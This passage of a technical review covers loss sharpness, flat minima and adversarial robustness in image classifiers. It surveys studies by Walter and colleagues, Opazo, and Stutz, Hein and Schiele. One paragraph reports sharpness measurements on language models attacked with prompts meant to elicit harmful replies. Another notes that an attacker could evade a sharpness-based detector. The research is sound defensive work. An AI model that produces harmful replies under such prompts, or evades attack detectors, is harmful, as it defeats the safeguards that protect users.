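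The closed form explains the whole pattern. Near the decision boundary, the network splits its probability between classes, so Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) is largest. Further past the boundary, the network becomes confident in a different class, and the sum returns to zero. The experiment also shows that PGD at the usual radius moves images far past the decision boundary of ordinary networks, so images close to the resulting adversarial examples are likely to be adversarial too.

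"Flat" here means low curvature. The loss on the correct label still has a large gradient in these regions, although Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly vanish there. In the table, one unit past the boundary, 10w has a curvature of 0.005 and a slope of 10, so the loss rises steeply in a nearly straight line. It levels off during the attack, probably because PGD moves up to 2/255 per step and so reaches its 8/255 limit after four steps in the same direction.

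Adversarial training pushed the flat region further away. The team trained WideResNet-28-4 networks on PGD images with radii from 1/255 to 8/255, then attacked them at 12/255. With training radii below 4/255, sharpness still rose and then fell, but later in the attack than in ordinary networks. With radii above 5/255, the attacked images stayed in sharp regions, but a 50-step attack at 24/255 moved them into flat ones. That radius is three times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and some images may no longer clearly show their original class, so it is less certain that the model is wrong in every flat region found this way.

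The pattern was weaker in three language models attacked with prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. For Vicuna-7B, average sharpness rose and then slowly fell. Guanaco-7B showed this less clearly, and Llama-2-7B-Chat stayed in comparatively sharp regions. However, individual prompts followed the full pattern in all three models.

The 2025 paper has two further results that count against treating flatness as a sign of safety. One compares an adversarially trained ResNet-18 with an ordinary one. The adversarially trained network's loss stayed low over distances about 20 times as long, but the trace of its last-layer Hessian was no smaller, at about 1.0 compared with 0.6 for the ordinary network. Walter and colleagues attribute this to the lower confidence of adversarially trained networks.

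The other result is a clear case of gradient masking by confident predictions. Multiplying an ordinary ResNet-18's last layer by 100 raised its accuracy under ten-step PGD at 8/255 from 0% to 93%, its clean accuracy, and lowered its average relative sharpness. But the adversarial images computed on the original network fooled the rescaled one every time. Someone who measured only sharpness and PGD accuracy would have seen a perfect correlation between flatness and robustness, even though the networks predict the same class for every input.

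Relative sharpness may still help detect attacks. A single threshold on it separated clean from adversarial CIFAR-10 images with about 92% accuracy for a WideResNet-28-4. Walter and colleagues call this result preliminary, and an attacker who knew about the threshold could stop the attack between the sharp ridge and the flat region.

### A loss increase 210 times the bound

In *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (September 2026), Opazo argues that relative sharpness as Walter and colleagues use it supports neither a robustness certificate nor a training penalty.

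The objection to the certificate is that it omits a slope term from the expansion of the loss, Δ‖W‖‖∇_Wℓ‖, where ∇_Wℓ is the gradient of one example's loss with respect to the last layer's weights. Walter and colleagues drop this term on the grounds that the weights are at a minimum. But trained weights minimize the average loss over a dataset, and the gradients of individual examples can cancel in that average without any of them being zero.

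Opazo's counterexample is small enough to check by hand. It has two classes, and its input is a single number that also serves as the feature. The training set contains the input 1 three times, twice with label 1 and once with label 0. The weights 0 and log 2 minimize the average loss by giving label 1 a probability of 2/3. The two examples with label 1 each push that probability up by 1/3, and the example with label 0 pushes it down by 2/3.

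For an example with label 1, the loss has a slope of −⅓ log 2, or about −0.23, so moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss by about 0.0023. The published bound allows a rise of only 0.000011, which is too small by a factor of more than 210. With a tolerance of 0.0001, the bound certifies a radius of 0.030, but this perturbation of 0.01 raises the loss by 23 times the tolerance.

Requiring a minimum for every example would not help. Cross-entropy loss on one example with non-zero features keeps falling as the weights grow, so it has no minimum at finite weights. High confidence doesn't help either, because it shrinks the slope and the curvature together.

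Opazo found that the omitted slope term matters in trained networks too. In five CIFAR-10 ResNets and 2,048 test images, he moved each image's features along the loss gradient by a small fraction of their length. For fractions up to 0.003, the loss rose by more than the curvature term in all 10,240 cases. The slope term was typically 10.6 times the curvature term at 0.001, and the two were about equal at 0.01. This comparison leaves out the cubic term, which can be large if L is large. But no quadratic-plus-cubic expression can bound the loss increase for sufficiently small steps, because a linear increase is larger there.

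The proposed repair keeps the slope. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, and D the largest distance between any two rows of W. For a feature perturbation d,

loss increase ≤ ‖d‖‖g‖ + (D²/8)‖d‖²

and the certified radius in feature space is

2τ / (‖g‖ + √(‖g‖² + D²τ/2))

Like the certificate of Entesari and colleagues, this is the lower bound of Theorem 1 from the CURE paper with a curvature limit that holds everywhere, here D²/4. For the counterexample, it gives a radius of 0.0004 instead of 0.030. In the trained networks, the repaired bound held in every test, but it was typically 4% above the true increase for the smallest steps and 38 times too high for steps of 0.01. Turning it into a guarantee for images still requires a limit on how much the feature extractor stretches distances, which is hard to obtain for a deep network.

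### Equal predictions, unequal sharpness

Opazo also objects that κ can change when the model's predictions do not. Adding the same vector to every row of W adds the same number to every logit, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. But the addition changes ‖W‖² and therefore κ. In the counterexample, adding 10 to both weights multiplies κ by about 446, and larger additions raise it without limit.

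The exact measure of Petzka and co-authors doesn't have this defect, which comes from the simple product in the closed form, an upper bound on that measure. Subtracting the average row from every row fixes the defect because it minimizes κ among all weights that make the same predictions. The centered bound is still loose. In small networks trained on modular addition, it was more than 100 times the exact measure.

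After ordinary training, the weights of five CIFAR-10 ResNets had a κ at most 12% above its centered value, and weight decay reduced the excess towards zero. But the common convention of fixing one class's row at zero doubles κ on average.

The effect is larger when κ is part of a training objective, as in a 2025 study by Ting Han and co-authors on whether flatness causes generalization. The gradient of κ contains ‖W‖² as a factor, so two copies of a network with identical predictions can receive different updates. Opazo prepared 45 such pairs, raising κ in one copy to 100 times its centered value, and applied the same training step to both copies. With the raw measure, the copies' predictions then differed in all 45 pairs. In five ResNets trained end to end on CIFAR-10, some class probabilities differed by at least 0.99. With the centered measure, the largest difference in the image experiments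 was below 10⁻¹². The factor of 100 is deliberately exaggerated, but the results show that the raw penalty depends on something other than the function the network computes.

Most of the attack findings still hold despite this critique. The weights are fixed during an attack, so a common shift multiplies κ by the same constant at every step, and κ still rises and falls in the same pattern. The exact measure also goes to zero when the network becomes confident. The guarantee holds only in its repaired form, which includes the slope. It is still local, because the certified feature radius is only √(8τ)/D even with zero slope. Multiplying the last layer by 100 also multiplies D by 100, which makes this maximum radius 100 times smaller. The rescaled network looks flatter at the image but has a smaller guaranteed radius when the slope is close to zero, because the bound accounts for the steep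 rise further out.

### Flatness of the robust loss

Networks trained on attacked images also provide evidence in favor of flat minima. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured how much the robust loss (the loss on PGD images) rises when the weights change. They perturbed each layer's weights by up to half their norm in ten random directions, recomputed the attack each time, and averaged the rise over test images. They also measured a worst case, using much smaller weight changes chosen to raise the loss as much as possible.

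Setting the size of the change relative to each layer makes the measure independent of weight scale. This matters because doubling the scale of the baseline network's weights cut its top weight-Hessian eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, and halving the scale raised it to 7,936, without affecting robustness.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 using many variants of adversarial training, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack for a selection of these variants. AWP perturbs the weights adversarially during training, and Entropy-SGD is an optimizer that seeks flat minima.

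| Variant | Robust accuracy, test | Average rise in robust loss | Worst-case rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 51.1% | 0.32 | 1.20 |
| AWP | 45.7% | 0.35 | 2.68 |
| TRADES | 43.3% | 0.57 | 2.25 |
| Entropy-SGD | 41.4% | 0.28 | 1.80 |
| SiLU activation | 40.0% | 1.71 | 4.20 |
| Label smoothing | 38.8% | 0.65 | 2.72 |
| Plain adversarial training | 37.2% | 1.21 | 6.48 |

Across all the networks, the robust loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85 with the average rise and 0.54 with the worst-case rise. Flatness worsened during robust overfitting, and stopping training early gave flatter minima. Data augmentation with AutoAugment improved both flatness and robustness. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2026) offers a theory of such gains. It gives a condition, based on flat minima, under which label-preserving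 augmentations make networks robust to shifts in the data.

The correlation between flatness and robustness is strong but does not show that flatness causes robustness. Methods that seek flat minima, such as AWP and Entropy-SGD, also improved robustness, which is closer to experimental evidence. But they made the network fit its training images less closely. Accuracy under attack on the training images was 89.3% for plain adversarial training and 53.9% for Entropy-SGD, so reduced overfitting might explain the gain even if flatness played no role. Entropy-SGD also produced the flattest network in the table by the average measure, but its robust accuracy was almost ten points below that of the network trained on extra images.

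Confidence is a further confound. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, nearly halved the average rise but added only 1.6 points of robust accuracy. Stutz and colleagues explain that once the robust loss is above 2.3, the level of random guessing, lowering it mostly makes errors less confident and removes few of them. The correlation is with the robust loss, which falls when errors become less confident even if their number stays the same.

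All of these networks were trained on attacked images, and the flatness measure also includes an attack. Stutz and colleagues warn that flatness of the clean loss cannot be expected to track robustness. Their result therefore concerns how well the robustness from adversarial training carries over to new images, and is not evidence that an ordinary network in a flat minimum would resist attack. They also didn't measure slope or curvature with respect to the input, so the correlation doesn't test the explanation behind CURE and LLR.
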